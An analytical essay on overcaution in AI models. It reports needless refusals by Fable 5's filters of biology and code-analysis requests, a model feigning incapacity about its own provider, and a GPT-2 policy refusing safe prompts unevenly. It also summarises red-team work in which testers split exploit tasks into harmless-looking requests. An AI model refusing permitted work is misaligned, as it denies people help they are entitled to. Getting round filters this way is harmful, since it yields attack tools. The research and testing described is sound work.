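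The same mechanism probably operates in reinforcement learning. When a policy scores above average for refusing a harmful prompt, training makes that refusal more likely. The update has the same direction as supervised training on the refusal, and the score only determines its size. Either kind of training could therefore make a policy overcautious in the same way, so the pattern of refusals alone wouldn't reveal which one caused the overcaution.

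### Why the written policy and the reward are harder to isolate

A developer's written policy partly determines which refusals count as overcautious. Under Anthropic's rules for general users, Fable's filters are meant to block most biology research tasks. If a filter blocks a virologist's request for help with a legitimate experiment, Anthropic may count the block as correct, while the virologist would call it a needless refusal.

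To measure the effect of the policy, a developer would have to train the same model twice, with the same examples and reward method but different rules, and test both versions on prompts labelled by people outside the company. OpenAI's published work on safe-completions doesn't isolate the policy, because the company changed its rules on illicit behaviour along with its training method. Similarly, Anthropic changed Fable 5.1's filters to allow users to look for vulnerabilities in source code, which Fable 5's had blocked, but it also updated the classifiers to make fewer mistakes.

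To isolate the effect of the reward, researchers have to train the same starting model on the same prompts with two different rewards. The Qwen team did this with a 4-billion-parameter model, and the guard-only reward caused severe over-refusal. The experiment shows that a badly designed reward can have this effect, but doesn't measure how much the rewards behind today's commercial models contribute. To measure that, a developer would have to test copies of a model saved before and after reinforcement learning, with the same system prompt and no filters. If refusals rose, the developer would still need a second run with a different reward, because the choice of training prompts could also have caused the rise.

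Conversations with a finished model can't separate these causes. Lee (2025), in *State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models*, analysed a single 86-turn conversation. The model readily assessed outside companies and even fictional organisations, but when Lee asked about its own provider or the provider's policies, it repeatedly said that the function wasn't available or that it couldn't judge without internal documents. Lee calls this "learned incapacity", after learned helplessness, in which people or animals stop trying after repeated events they can't control.

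Lee models the tendency to refuse as σ(β(A − C)), where A is the pressure from safety rules, C is the model's competence at the task, and β is how sharply refusals respond to the difference. But Lee infers both A and C from the conversation, so a refusal can be taken as evidence of high pressure, and that pressure then used to explain the refusal. Lee presents the formula as a description of behaviour and makes no claim about its cause.

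The paper's title mentions RLHF, but the same behaviour could come from supervised examples or from a system prompt that told the model not to discuss its provider. In some cases the model may have lacked the information. The conversation is still a useful reminder that single-prompt tests can miss a pattern that appears over many turns. A researcher could follow up by replaying it with different system prompts and with copies of the model from different stages of training.

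### Who bears the cost of caution

Anthropic's constitution for Claude says that needless refusals do harm and are not a safe default. The best argument for this is that harmless requests far outnumber harmful ones, so even a low rate of needless refusal affects many people. If one sensitive request in a thousand is harmful, then at the rates in Anthropic's tests, the claude.ai system prompt would cause about 70 needless refusals for every harmful answer it prevented. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm the answer would have done.

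Filters make sense on the same reasoning if the possible harm is grave enough. Write p for the chance that a flagged request is dangerous, D for the harm from answering a dangerous request, and c for the cost of blocking a harmless one. Blocking does less harm on average when

p × D > (1 − p) × c.

If one flagged request in 100,000 is dangerous, D has to be about 100,000 times as large as c. A developer could easily believe that about help with a biological weapon, but hardly about most questions on everyday software. Constantin reports that Anthropic says its tests found Fable 5 could give someone trying to make a bioweapon significant help that they couldn't find elsewhere. The company also argues that bad actors can present dangerous requests as ordinary research, because developing a live vaccine, for example, means growing the pathogen it protects against.

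Sending blocked requests to an older model makes c smaller, because the user still gets an answer. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5: The System Card* (2026), argues that without the filters, most users would realistically have had no access to Fable at all. Having the older model answer 5% of the time is better than having it answer every time. Mowshowitz also wants Anthropic to bring that rate down to 1% and then 0.1%. The argument justifies releasing a model with imperfect filters, but not keeping blocks that add no protection.

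At launch, Fable 5's filters blocked almost all biology questions, which affected people with health questions, among others. The August update was meant to let through far more questions about symptoms, lab results and basic biology. Some users also reported that harmless requests had stopped their sessions mid-task.

Fable 5.1 refused none of the benign prompts about suicide and self-harm on the API, and 0.45% on claude.ai. Anthropic judged its responses appropriate throughout in 60% of longer conversations on these subjects on the API and 94% on claude.ai. The margins of error are wide (14 and 7 points), but the difference is large enough to support adding safety instructions for these subjects, even if they cause a few more refusals.

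Security researchers lose more when a filter blocks them, because they often need the strongest model available. Developpez.com's *Les chercheurs en cybersécurité sont mécontents des mesures de sécurité* (2026) reports researchers' complaints that Fable 5's filters reacted to keywords and blocked even simple code analysis. In Anthropic's own tests of cyber capability, its classifiers intervened so consistently that Fable 5.1 performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8, the older model that answered in its place.

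Anthropic now tries to allow or block a technique according to who gains most from it. Fable 5.1's filters allow users to search source code for vulnerabilities, because defenders usually have it. They block the same search in compiled programs, which Anthropic considers more useful to attackers, though it accepts some people have innocent reasons for it.

Outside tests suggest that these filters stop most attacks. The security company Gray Swan used an automated attacker to put 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions to Fable 5.1, and got useful information on only two, both dual-use. A legitimate researcher asking the other 98 dual-use questions might also have failed to get a useful answer.

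Another company, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours attacking the filters without getting a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In ten sessions, its testers split the task into requests that looked defensive or educational, which Anthropic's policy allows. Four of those sessions led to an exploit, but only with help from a second, weaker model. To stop this approach, Anthropic would have to block requests that are harmless on their own, which would affect many more ordinary users.

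Anthropic invites organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research to apply for access to Mythos, which has looser filters than Fable (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). This helps established laboratories and security teams, but students, patients and hobbyists are less likely to qualify and will still face Fable's filters.

Overcaution is harder to assess on questions about identity. Chehbouni and colleagues trained a GPT-2 policy that refused safe prompts about some groups far more often than safe prompts about others. Anthropic's overall refusal rate is too low to allow such a large gap across many prompts, but it combines 16 policy areas and counts only refusals. A current model could still give vaguer answers about some groups than about others without changing that rate.
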